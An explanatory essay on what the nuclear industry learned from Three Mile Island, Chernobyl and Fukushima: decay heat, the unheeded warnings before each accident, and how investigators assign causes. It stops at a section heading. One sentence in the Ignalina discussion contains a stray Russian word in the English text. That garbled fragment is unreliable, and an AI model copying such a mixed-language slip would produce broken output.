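# How the nuclear power industry learned from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

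## The three accidents and the terms needed to discuss them

Nuclear reactors have supplied electricity commercially since the 1950s. Three accidents have shaped how the industry works more than anything else in that time: Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Road engineers can look for patterns in thousands of crashes a year, but the nuclear industry has had to redesign itself on the evidence of two or three accidents, which happened years or decades apart, in different kinds of reactor and under different governments.

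With so few cases, it is hard to know which features of an accident are general and which belong to one plant. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012), a survey of what the industry took from its accidents, describes a common reaction in other countries, which is that their own reactors are built or run differently. This is sometimes true, which makes it hard to argue with, and judging whether it is true in a given case takes a little physics.

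### Heat that does not stop

A power reactor uses heat from splitting atoms to make steam, which drives a turbine. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus may split, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Control rods regulate this chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Driving all the rods in at once stops the reaction, and engineers call this rapid shutdown a scram. Water flows through the core, which holds the fuel, and carries the heat away. In a boiling water reactor, this water turns to steam in the core. In a pressurised water reactor, high pressure keeps the core's water liquid, and its heat passes to a separate water circuit where the steam forms.

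A scram stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments of split atoms keep heating the fuel as they decay. This decay heat starts at six or seven per cent of full power and falls to about one per cent within a few hours. A reactor that generates 900 megawatts of electricity produces roughly three times as much heat, so one per cent is about 27 megawatts, enough to boil away about forty tonnes of water an hour. Cooling therefore has to continue for days and weeks after shutdown, and the pumps that provide it usually need electricity from a source other than the stopped reactor.

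Uranium fuel pellets sit inside cladding, thin metal tubes that keep the radioactive fragments out of the water. The cladding is usually a zirconium alloy. If cooling fails, the fuel heats the alloy until it reacts with steam, which damages the cladding and produces hydrogen, an explosive gas, and more heat. The steel vessel and pipes of the cooling circuit form the next barrier. In most designs, a gas-tight shell called the containment surrounds the whole reactor.

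Defence in depth means arranging protection in several independent layers, so that no single failure causes a release. Blandford and May trace the idea to DuPont's chemical engineers, who built the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, during the Second World War. The technology was unfamiliar, so they drew on their experience with chemical plants and put several barriers between the workers and the hazard. Backup pumps, spare power supplies and evacuation plans are layers too. The most important part of the definition is that the layers are independent, because a flood or a power cut can disable several at once.

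The design basis is the set of accidents and natural hazards that a plant must be designed to withstand, such as a pipe break of a certain size, an earthquake of a certain strength, or a flood of a certain height. Engineers build in margins, so a plant may well survive something worse, but nobody has had to show that it will.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was a pressurised water reactor that had begun operating the year before the accident. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American nuclear safety regulator, describes what happened. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, followed by the reactor. Because less heat was leaving the core's cooling circuit, the pressure there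 rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as intended. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open while an indicator in the control room showed it closed.

Cooling water now poured out as steam, and the operators did not know it. They had no instrument for the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. They judged the level from the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the cooling circuit's pressure, and it appeared to be filling up. Operators were wary of letting the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that automatic systems were sending in. The main coolant pumps began to vibrate as pressure fell, and the operators turned those off too. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, the circuit lost over a third of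 its water in the first 100 minutes, and the valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes.

The water fell below the top of the core, and part of the fuel melted. Overheating that damages or melts a reactor's fuel is called core damage, or core melt, whether or not much radioactivity escapes. According to an older NRC fact sheet, federal and state officials did not know at the time that the core had melted. Workers did not lift the head off the reactor vessel until July 1984, and they removed the fuel between October 1985 and January 1990.

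The NRC estimates that the two million people living around the site received an average dose of about 1 millirem above the natural background, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray. One millirem equals 0.01 millisievert (mSv), the unit used outside the United States. The agency reports no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public. The accident destroyed a nearly new reactor, but the containment held in most of the radioactive material. How far the operators were to blame is still disputed.

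### Chernobyl, 26 April 1986

In the Soviet accident, by contrast, the chain reaction itself ran out of control. Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water cools the fuel but blocks of graphite slow the neutrons down. Slow neutrons split uranium much more readily than fast ones. In most Western reactors water does both jobs, so the reaction fades if the water boils away. In an RBMK the water mainly affected the reaction by absorbing neutrons, so under some conditions boiling increased the power, which caused more boiling.

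The staff at Chernobyl were running a test during a planned shutdown to find out whether a turbine coasting to a halt could still drive the cooling pumps for the short time before diesel generators took over. They had switched off safety systems. Power fell far lower than planned, and the operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it, which made the reactor unstable and left them little reserve capacity to control it. As the turbine slowed, the flow of water fell. The scram that followed was meant to shut the reactor down, but it added power for a few seconds because the rods carried graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons, and as the rods entered, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core.

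The surge caused steam explosions that destroyed the reactor and tore open the building. The reactor had no Western-style containment, and the core lay exposed to the air. The fullest account of what followed is *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011) by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses the effects of radiation. Large releases of radioactive material lasted about ten days. They declined for five days after the first burst, rose again, and then stopped abruptly.

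Two workers died in the immediate aftermath. Among plant staff and emergency workers, 134 developed acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very high dose, and 28 of them died of it. The clearest harm to the wider population came from contaminated milk. Iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's thyroid glands, and the authorities were slow to stop people drinking the milk. In its 2000 report, UNSCEAR counted fewer than 1,800 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. By 2006 the number was above 6,000. UNSCEAR attributes a substantial fraction of these cancers to radiation, and 15 had been fatal by 2005.

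Several groups have used risk models to project further cancer deaths. Their estimated increases in cancer mortality range from 3 per cent in the most affected districts to 0.01 per cent in the rest of Europe. UNSCEAR declined to give a number for people exposed to low doses because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. It found no persuasive evidence of other health effects in the general population, but it also said that increases at such doses would be too small to detect. Death tolls for Chernobyl differ widely mostly because some estimates multiply a tiny risk by a very large population and others do not.

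### Fukushima Daiichi, 11 March 2011

Fukushima Daiichi had six boiling water reactors on Japan's east coast, the oldest commissioned in 1971. The three that were running scrammed when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and diesel generators started to power the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami higher than the plant's design basis flooded the site, including the backup electrical equipment. Engineers call the result a station blackout, the loss of all power from outside and inside the plant.

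From then on, decay heat caused the damage. Blandford and May report that backup means of injecting water failed and that delays in pumping in seawater with portable equipment let the fuel overheat. All three cores melted. Hot cladding reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which collected in the reactor buildings and exploded. UNSCEAR's 2020 report on the accident, *Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation*, attributes the releases of radioactive material to these explosions, deliberate venting of gas and leaks. The releases began on 12 March and varied greatly over the following week. By early April the release rate was thousands of times lower.

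Late on the first day, the authorities ordered people within 3 km of the plant to leave, and on the second day they widened the zone to 20 km. Between April and June they also moved most residents out of areas farther away where fallout might give a dose above 20 mSv in a year. UNSCEAR estimates that evacuation spared adults in some municipalities up to about 40 mSv on average, though in several of its evacuation scenarios people received about as much as if they had stayed at home. But some frail patients died when hospitals and nursing homes were evacuated in haste, and many families who left lost their homes and livelihoods. UNSCEAR acknowledges such distress and disruption as important but outside its mandate.

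According to the UN Information Service (2021), UNSCEAR's 2020 report on Fukushima found no documented adverse health effects among residents that could be directly attributed to radiation. It also found that future effects were "unlikely to be discernible", meaning that statistical studies would probably not detect any that occurred. Doctors have found many more thyroid cancers in the region's children than they expected, but the committee judges, on the balance of the evidence, that this is the result of extremely sensitive screening. Kataoka, writing for a Japanese citizens' group in *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, disagrees with the assessment and calls it "unilateral".

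### The accidents compared

The table gives releases of iodine-131 and caesium-137 in petabecquerels (PBq), a unit of radioactivity equal to a million billion atomic decays per second. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and accounts for most of the lasting contamination. The Chernobyl evacuation figure comes from UNSCEAR's *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident*, an annex to its 2008 report.

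| | Three Mile Island 2 | Chernobyl 4 | Fukushima Daiichi 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Feedwater pumps stopped; relief valve stuck open | Low-power test on an unstable reactor | Earthquake, then tsunami |
| Reactor type | Pressurised water | RBMK (graphite and water) | Boiling water |
| Release | Very small, mainly gases | Iodine about 1,760 PBq; caesium about 85 PBq | Iodine 100–500 PBq; caesium 6–20 PBq |
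| People evacuated | No general order; officials advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave | 115,000 | More than 100,000 |
| Health effects of radiation | None detectable (NRC) | 28 deaths from acute radiation syndrome; a substantial share of over 6,000 thyroid cancers by 2006 (UNSCEAR) | None documented among residents (UNSCEAR) |
| INES level | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The last row refers to the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, introduced in 1990. It runs from minor anomalies up to level 7, and raters consider harm to people and the environment, the state of the plant's barriers, and how much of the defence in depth had been lost. Blandford and May call it qualitative and somewhat subjective. It is also coarse at the top. Fukushima shares level 7 with Chernobyl, although UNSCEAR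 estimates that it released about 10 per cent as much iodine and 20 per cent as much caesium.

Some of the reasons UNSCEAR gives for that gap, and for the still larger one in health effects, concern engineering and administration. The Japanese reactors had containments, which held back most of what escaped from the molten fuel, and Japan evacuated people and restricted contaminated food more effectively than the Soviet authorities had. Other reasons were a matter of luck. About 80 per cent of the airborne release blew out over the Pacific, and the accident happened in March, earlier in the growing season than Chernobyl in late April, so less fallout reached crops and milk. An accident's toll is therefore a poor measure of how well the plant was protected, which is a reason to look also at how close the plant came to disaster.

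### Who runs the plants, and what they count

In the United States and Japan, electricity companies own and run most nuclear plants under licence from a government regulator. In the Soviet Union, the state owned, ran and regulated the plants. Regulators have not always been independent of the industry they regulate. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how Congress in 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. The United States split the commission in 1974, creating the NRC, but Japan had still not made a similar split when the tsunami struck.

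Companies and regulators measure operating experience in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The world's 400 or so power reactors add about 400 reactor-years each year. An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of reactor-years. The three accidents destroyed five reactor cores, so the rate depends on whether you count accidents or destroyed cores.

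A precursor is an event or condition that did little harm but contained part of the sequence that leads to core damage. For example, a relief valve might stick open at low power, and an operator might notice and isolate it in time. Precursors are far more common than accidents, so they give the industry more events to learn from. Blandford and May found that all three accidents had precursors, though often at another plant or in another country.

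## Warnings that went unheeded before each accident

### Davis-Besse and the relief valve

In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors at both plants. As pressure in the cooling circuit fell, some of the water boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, towards the open valve. The reading on the pressurizer's water-level gauge therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators trusted the gauge and cut back the emergency cooling, as the crew at Three Mile Island later did. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they stopped the leak by shutting a block valve in the same pipe. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, so it had little decay heat, and the incident had no serious consequences.

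The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* is the main public record of who knew about this danger. President Carter appointed the commission two weeks after the accident. It found that people in three organisations had understood the danger more than a year before the accident.

One was a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, who wrote in an internal memorandum that if the same thing had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. He wanted the company to send operators clear instructions. Another was an NRC official, who pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. The third was Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. He had worked out why a rising pressurizer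 level and falling pressure could mislead a crew. His analysis went to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and took nine months to reply.

Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had investigated the incident at Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident. Neither told the companies running similar reactors what their operators should do. According to the Kemeny Commission, an engineer's warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if heeded.

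This type of valve had failed nine times before, all at Babcock & Wilcox plants, according to the Kemeny Commission's findings. Blandford and May give the number as eleven and credit the commission, but the commission's own figure is safer. The manufacturer did not tell its customers about these failures, and its training course for operators did not draw attention to them.

One of the earlier relief valve failures happened at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 itself, about a year before the accident. The plant then fitted an indicator light in the control room, but it showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, not whether it had closed, so it misled the operators on the morning of the accident. The heat of the pipe beyond the valve might have alerted them, but they were used to it. The plant's procedures required them to shut the block valve if that pipe went above 130°F (54°C), yet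 it had been well above that for weeks and nobody had done so.

A bulletin about Davis-Besse might not have helped. Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran Three Mile Island, received reports from other plants, but the Kemeny Commission found that the analysts who sorted them had no nuclear background and no instructions on what to look for. Reports sometimes took months to reach the right person, then often waited months more in the training department, which gave one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. The company also applied its quality checks to equipment on a "safety-related" list. The relief valve was not on the list, and the NRC did not require it to be.

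### Leningrad, Ignalina and the control rods

In 1975, part of the core melted in an RBMK reactor at the Leningrad plant. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, an online extract from a longer history, reports at least thirteen serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl. The authorities treated these accidents as state secrets and withheld information about them even from the industry's managers and operators.

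The Leningrad accident led to a new rule on the operating reactivity margin, the amount of neutron absorption that the control rods in the core still provide, counted in whole rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, described the rule in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. An RBMK normally ran with a margin of 28 to 32 rods. Below 26, the operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread through a very large core.

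Dyatlov was in charge of the test that destroyed the reactor, and he had an obvious interest in blaming the rules. But the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment by the agency's safety advisory group, describes the operators' understanding in much the same way. The operators did not know that a low margin also worsened the two effects that destroyed the reactor: the extra power from boiling and the surge at the start of a scram. The plant's computer, about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin. By 1 a.m. on the day of the accident, the margin had fallen below the limit, and the advisory group thinks the operator probably did not know its value during the critical part of the test.

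Soviet engineers had seen the problem with the scram in 1983, three years before the Chernobyl accident, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. They moved the control rods one at a time to measure their effect, and found that a rod leaving its highest position briefly strengthened the chain reaction. According to a letter about these tests, published in an unofficial translation by the website Forgotten Chernobyl, slightly smaller effects of the same kind had appeared earlier in Chernobyl's Unit 3 and in Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded.

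The measured effects were small. The largest in the Ignalina letter was 0.03β, where β is the fraction of neutrons that appear after a delay. An excess of about one β lets the power rise uncontrollably in a fraction of a second. The effect could be much larger in a reactor with a different distribution of power and most of its rods fully withdrawn.

The chief designer of the RBMK informed the other plants of the finding. According to the IAEA group, he said that he would change the design but did not, and the plants did not adopt the procedures he recommended in the meantime. The design organisation also announced that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many in the industry seem to have believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, but they occurred in almost every detail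 on 26 April 1986.

### Floods at Le Blayais and Fukushima

On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm pushed the Gironde estuary over the dykes around Le Blayais, a nuclear plant in south-western France. Water ran into underground rooms and disabled some of the pumps that would have cooled the reactors in an emergency. Enough equipment still worked to keep the plant safe, and no radioactive material escaped. The operator, Électricité de France (EDF), raised the dykes and reviewed flood protection at its other plants.

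Blandford and May treat the flood as a precursor of Fukushima from which every country with a reactor near water could have learned. They also object to describing both events as "once in a thousand years". The phrase gives the frequency at a single site, but it sounds like a reason to do nothing. If 200 sites around the world each faced such a flood once in a thousand years, independently of one another, one of them should flood about every five years.

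The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, had been calculating tsunami heights since 2002. That year the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating the largest tsunami a nuclear plant might face. TEPCO used it to prepare Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, and the government accepted the method as its standard. The society has since acknowledged the criticism its engineers received for this.

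A TEPCO team reassessed the risk after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. According to Greenpeace's *Lessons from Fukushima*, the team reported in 2007 that there was a 10 per cent chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more within 50 years, or roughly one chance in 500 each year. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but the estimate is TEPCO's own. However, a 6-metre wave would have threatened the seawater pumps on the shore without reaching the buildings of Units 1 to 4, which stood about 10 metres above the sea.

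TEPCO's 2008 calculation was more alarming. Japan Press Weekly reported after the accident that the company had assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima, similar to a historical one off Iwate, farther north, and calculated a resulting tsunami of between 8.4 and 15.7 metres. A government body for earthquake research had given the assumption some support in 2002, when it argued that an earthquake of this kind could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, including stretches where no such earthquake was on record.

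In June 2008 the engineers' results reached Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's division for nuclear plant sites. *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), a press account of what the company later disclosed, reports that he approved a plan to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to review its method. Ichiro Takekuro, the executive vice president in charge of nuclear plants, had heard of the result by June 2010. The board did not discuss it, and the company took no specific measures to protect the plant. TEPCO explained that it had to check whether the calculation was accurate.

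TEPCO did some of this checking. Researchers had been finding evidence that a very large tsunami, the Jogan tsunami, struck the same coast in the ninth century. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, asked a panel on nuclear regulation why it had not dealt with Jogan at all, and called this unacceptable. TEPCO's own timeline lists a survey for sediment that the Jogan tsunami might have left. The surveyors found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture, which would have encouraged anyone who hoped the high estimate was wrong.

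TEPCO's staff gave the results to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, on 7 March 2011, in a meeting that lasted half an hour or a little more. Four days later, a wave about as high as TEPCO had calculated flooded the plant. The earthquake that caused it was much larger than the one TEPCO had assumed, so the engineers had been right about the height partly by chance.

### Where the information stopped

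Secrecy explains only part of the Soviet case. It kept plant staff from learning about Leningrad, so they had a rule without the reason for it, and a rule is easier to break when its purpose looks minor. But the designer did tell the other plants about Ignalina. Nor did American law stop Babcock & Wilcox from writing to its customers. TEPCO kept its calculation from the regulator for almost three years, but during that time Okamura was making a similar argument to the regulator's own panel.

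Before the American accident, nobody had the job of comparing plants. Babcock & Wilcox had records of valve failures from all its customers, and the NRC had a warning from one of its own officials as well as Michelson's analysis, but nobody was responsible for comparing these documents and deciding what followed from them. American power companies later gave that work to INPO, which they set up after the accident.

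Getting information across national borders was less of a problem than seeing that it applied. The Kemeny Commission published its findings in 1979, and anyone in Moscow could have read them. But in his foreword to the 1992 reassessment of Chernobyl, the IAEA's director general concluded that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, and he put systematic study of operating experience first among them. Blandford and May describe the usual reaction, which is that our own reactors are different. This can be correct, since an RBMK has no pressurizer, and the height of a Pacific tsunami can't be predicted from a storm in an estuary.

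A foreign engineer who checks whether his own plant has the same part, or faces the same storm, can truthfully report that it does not. He would have to describe the event more generally to find a useful lesson. At Three Mile Island, operators could not directly measure the quantity that mattered most and relied on one that usually rose and fell with it. At Le Blayais, flooding disabled several layers of protection at once because they were on the same low ground. Both descriptions fit plants of quite different designs, but writing them takes judgement, and a reader who does not want to spend money can always object that they are too vague.

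Companies and designers also set warnings aside without rejecting them. Babcock & Wilcox spent nine months on a reply to Michelson. The RBMK's designer promised a modification. TEPCO commissioned a review from the body whose method had produced the lower figure. Each response was defensible, and further study of a doubtful calculation is normal engineering practice. But all three plants kept operating as before while the questions were open, and nobody had set a deadline for resolving them.

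### Could anyone have picked these out beforehand?

These warnings may look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The relief valve had stuck open nine times without a core melting, and a manager in 1978 could have read that record as evidence that operators coped well with stuck valves. The control-rod effect had appeared at Ignalina and at two reactors at Chernobyl without hurting anyone. An investigator who works backwards from an accident will find the memorandum that predicted it, but will have no reason to look for memoranda about accidents that never happened. If Babcock & Wilcox had a hundred of those in its files, its failure to act on this one would be much more forgivable. A fair judgment would require knowing how many there were, which can't be learned from investigating a single accident.

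Still, some of these warnings could have been recognized at the time. At Davis-Besse, the valve had failed, the gauge had misled the crew and the crew had cut back the cooling. The main difference from Three Mile Island was that the reactor was not at high power, as plants are for most of their working lives. The engineer who wrote the memorandum pointed this out before the Three Mile Island accident. This suggests asking of any incident what else would have had to go wrong for the core to be damaged, and how unusual that would have been. An incident that would have damaged the core if the plant had been running normally deserves more attention than one that would have required three more rare failures. A government risk study of 1974 had also given reason to worry about small leaks. As the Kemeny Commission pointed out, the study found them much more likely than the bursting of a large pipe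 and capable of the same consequences, yet the NRC continued to concentrate on large breaks.

The Ignalina warning only partly meets this test, because an accident also required the reactor to be in an unusual state. It stood out because the fault affected the scram, which operators use when other things have gone wrong. A scram that increases power is most dangerous when they have nothing else left to try. The измеренный effect was small, which was a reason to work out how large it could become. The chief designer had already concluded that the rods needed changing, so it is hard to argue that their importance is clear only in hindsight.

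Cost also weakens the objection, because a cheap precaution can be justified even if accidents are hard to predict. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost at least $1 billion. If new instructions and training for every Babcock & Wilcox plant had cost $1 million, a chance greater than one in a thousand of preventing such an accident would have justified them. The company could have acted on hundreds of false alarms, and the policy would still have been worthwhile if it prevented one such accident. Operators who receive hundreds of new instructions will stop reading them, which limits how many a company can usefully issue. But a limit on withdrawing control rods, at about seventeen reactors of one type, was unlikely to overwhelm operators.

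The objection is strongest for Fukushima. A sea wall against a 15-metre wave is expensive, the calculation assumed an earthquake that had never been recorded there, and the sediment survey provided some evidence against it. TEPCO's engineers could not have known in 2008 that the wave was less than three years away. Blandford and May observe that the industry has more readily adopted lessons that also make plants run better, such as standard procedures, than those that require spending now against an uncertain disaster, such as flood defences.

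TEPCO did not need to know whether the 2008 estimate was right to ask what a wave that high would do. Greenpeace cites a report by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organisation, a government body, on a reactor about the size of Fukushima's Units 2 and 3. The report predicted that the plant would lose every source of power if a 15-metre tsunami struck a 13-metre breakwater. Considered together with the 2008 estimate, this prediction would have drawn attention to the backup generators and switchboards, many of which were in basements. Moving some of them to higher ground or putting them behind watertight doors would have cost far less than a wall and helped in any flood. The Japanese parliament's investigation, as quoted by the International House of Japan (2026), found a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO". On this evidence the charge is fair, even though the high estimate might have been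 wrong, because the company let its doubts about the wall delay the cheaper measures as well.

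## How investigators turn one accident into lessons

Every accident has dozens of necessary conditions, and investigators have to decide which ones to call causes. When they call TEPCO's handling of risk a cause of the Fukushima accident, they are choosing one condition out of many. The accident also required a huge earthquake, a plant on low ground, generators in basements and fuel that stays hot after an emergency shutdown. If any one of these had been absent, the three cores would probably have survived.

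Investigators mostly choose as causes the conditions that were unusual or that somebody could have changed. Nobody names decay heat as the cause of Three Mile Island, although the fuel would not have melted without it, because every reactor produces decay heat and no engineer can prevent it. This is sensible, but it makes the choice of cause depend partly on who is investigating, since a court looks for a person who broke a rule and an engineer looks for a part to redesign.

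Investigators also have to decide how far back to trace the causes of an accident. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they trusted a gauge, and they trusted it because the manufacturer and the NRC had not passed on what they knew. An investigator could stop at any point in this chain and truthfully report a cause.

Accident investigators usually study only the plant that had the accident, so they cannot make the comparison a medical researcher would make between sick and healthy people. If they find poor training there, they do not know whether training was just as poor at the dozens of plants that did not melt down. The Kemeny Commission recognised this difficulty. It had examined one power company, one manufacturer and the NRC, and it extended its conclusions to the rest of the industry only to the extent that those organisations were typical.

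### Learning from a sample of one

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn when history is "not generous with experience". It describes three ways to learn more from a single case: examining it in more detail, interpreting it in more than one way, and studying events that nearly happened or might have happened.

Investigators can learn more from one accident by studying it in detail, because it contains many smaller events. The Kemeny Commission's staff took more than 150 formal depositions, from which they could learn about alarms, shift changes, telephone calls and training courses. Other plants have these too, so the evidence is also relevant to them. It also helps to interpret the accident in several ways, because an engineer, a psychologist and an accountant will notice different things in the same two hours.

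Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, led the NRC's own inquiry into Three Mile Island. During the accident, a supervisor who had just arrived at the plant suggested shutting the block valve, which finally stopped the leak. Rogovin's staff asked what would have happened if nobody had shut it. They concluded, before anyone had seen the core, that a large part of the fuel would have started to melt within another 30 to 60 minutes. When workers opened the reactor vessel years later, they found that about half the core had melted anyway.

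March and his colleagues judge learning by whether it is reliable and valid. It is reliable if people in the organisation come to share a stable, public understanding of what happened, and valid if that understanding lets them predict and control what happens next. The researchers warn that their methods do not guarantee agreement, valid knowledge or even the organisation's survival.

The two standards can also conflict. People can agree firmly on a mistaken account, and someone with a better one may fail to persuade them. More detail does not necessarily help, since people can build more explanations from a richer record. An imagined accident is only as good as the investigators' understanding of the plant, which the real accident has just called into question.

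### Three Mile Island and the operators

The Kemeny Commission found that the operators at Three Mile Island had turned an incident into a serious accident. If they had left the emergency cooling on, the stuck valve would have done little harm. But the commission attributed their actions to gaps in their training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones.

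*Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, a chapter of Blandford and May's survey for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, sorts most of the commission's recommendations under four themes taken from Joseph Rees, a scholar of nuclear regulation: management, rules, learning from experience and professionalism. Only professionalism mainly concerned the people who ran the plants day to day. Executives had treated nuclear plants much like coal-fired ones, watching the output and leaving the rest to others. The rules were so extensive that operators could believe a plant that met them all was completely safe.

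Rogovin and his deputy, George Frampton, published their findings in *Three Mile Island* (1980). They also traced the operators' errors to training, procedures and instruments, but they put more weight on management. They thought the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management, not hardware, and they criticized the management of the NRC, which had commissioned them, as severely as they criticized the power company. The NRC had traditionally left the management of plants to their owners, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences chapter.

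The agreement between the two inquiries is only somewhat reassuring. They studied the same plant in the same year and questioned many of the same people, so they could easily have made the same mistake. Davis-Besse provides better evidence because it was a separate event, in which another company's crew made the same error with the same kind of gauge. When two crews with similar training make the same error, replacing the individuals is unlikely to prevent a third case.

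This argument has limits, because avoiding this emergency did not require complete knowledge of the reactor. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) recounts how the sociologist Brian Wynne took the argument further. He held that the operators had responded rationally to ambiguous rules and information, and that anyone who imagines more competent operators avoiding the emergency is assuming that somebody could know the reactor completely. But Michelson had worked out on paper why the gauge would mislead a crew, and the operators at Davis-Besse found their leak in about 20 minutes.

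A broken rule is also not necessarily the cause of an accident. At Three Mile Island, someone had left two valves shut, which blocked emergency water from reaching the steam generators, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. This serious lapse added to the confusion, but the Kemeny Commission concluded that it made no significant difference to the outcome.

People tend to forget much of this when they recall the commission's report. Even John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol who is generally sceptical of blaming operators, writes that the commission "pointed to operator error as the cause". The commission identified operator error as one cause, but it spent most of its effort on the causes behind that error.

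### Chernobyl and the missing evidence

In August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl accident, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented its account to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) relied on this account for its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. The group attributed the disaster mainly to a remarkable range of operator errors and violations, which features of the reactor had made worse. The Soviet courts took a similar view and, Downer notes, convicted the plant's director and five others.

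The delegation told the meeting that boiling could increase the power of an RBMK, and that the operators had run the reactor with too few control rods in the core. But it did not explain how much the rods themselves could increase the power once the operators started a scram. The advisory group also lacked the history of warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina.

As censorship eased, Soviet specialists reopened the question of what caused the Chernobyl accident. A commission set up by the state safety inspectorate reported in 1991, and a second group of Soviet experts reviewed the evidence. INSAG published both reports with its own 1992 reassessment, INSAG-7. By then, INSAG thought the scram might well have been the decisive event.

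The new evidence also changed the list of violations. Dyatlov's crew had run the reactor at about 200 megawatts of heat, when the test plan called for at least 700. The Soviet account treated this as forbidden, but no rule had prohibited it. There was also no rule against running all eight main pumps together. The crew had disconnected the emergency cooling system. This had not affected the course of the accident, but the advisory group still regarded it as a sign of a careless attitude.

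The operators were also accused of blocking a signal that would have scrammed the reactor automatically when the turbine stopped. In 1986 this seemed to have removed the last chance to save the reactor. But that judgment depended on the physics. If a scram could add power in the state the reactor was in, an earlier scram might not have saved it.

INSAG-7 still faulted the operators for poor judgement, in particular for going on with the test after the reactor had reached a state that no procedure covered. But it now put the reactor's physics and the design of its control rods first in importance, along with the failure of designers and regulators to investigate known dangers or explain them to the people running the plants.

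Chernobyl is the clearest case of the problem that March and his co-authors describe. Within months of the accident in 1986, experts from many countries agreed on an account of it, and important parts of that account were wrong. Interpreting the evidence in more ways would have helped only a little, because the Soviet government held nearly all of it. It was also running more than a dozen other RBMK reactors. It could replace a reckless crew, but a design fault would have cast doubt on all of those reactors.

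INSAG introduced the phrase "safety culture" in the first of the two reports, in 1986, to describe what the operators at Chernobyl seemed to lack. *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in both organisations and individuals, that ensure as an overriding priority that safety issues get the attention their significance deserves. A year later, INSAG-7 revised much of the 1986 account but kept the term, applying it to Soviet designers and regulators as well as operators.

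Safety culture can easily become a circular explanation. Investigators see that an organisation neglected a danger, conclude that its culture was poor, and then blame the neglect on that culture. The term explains more if someone can recognise a poor culture before an accident, for example by checking how long engineers wait for an answer to a warning. Babcock & Wilcox's nine-month delay and the unmodified control rods would both have been evidence of a poor culture even if no accident had followed.

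### Fukushima and the "man-made" disaster

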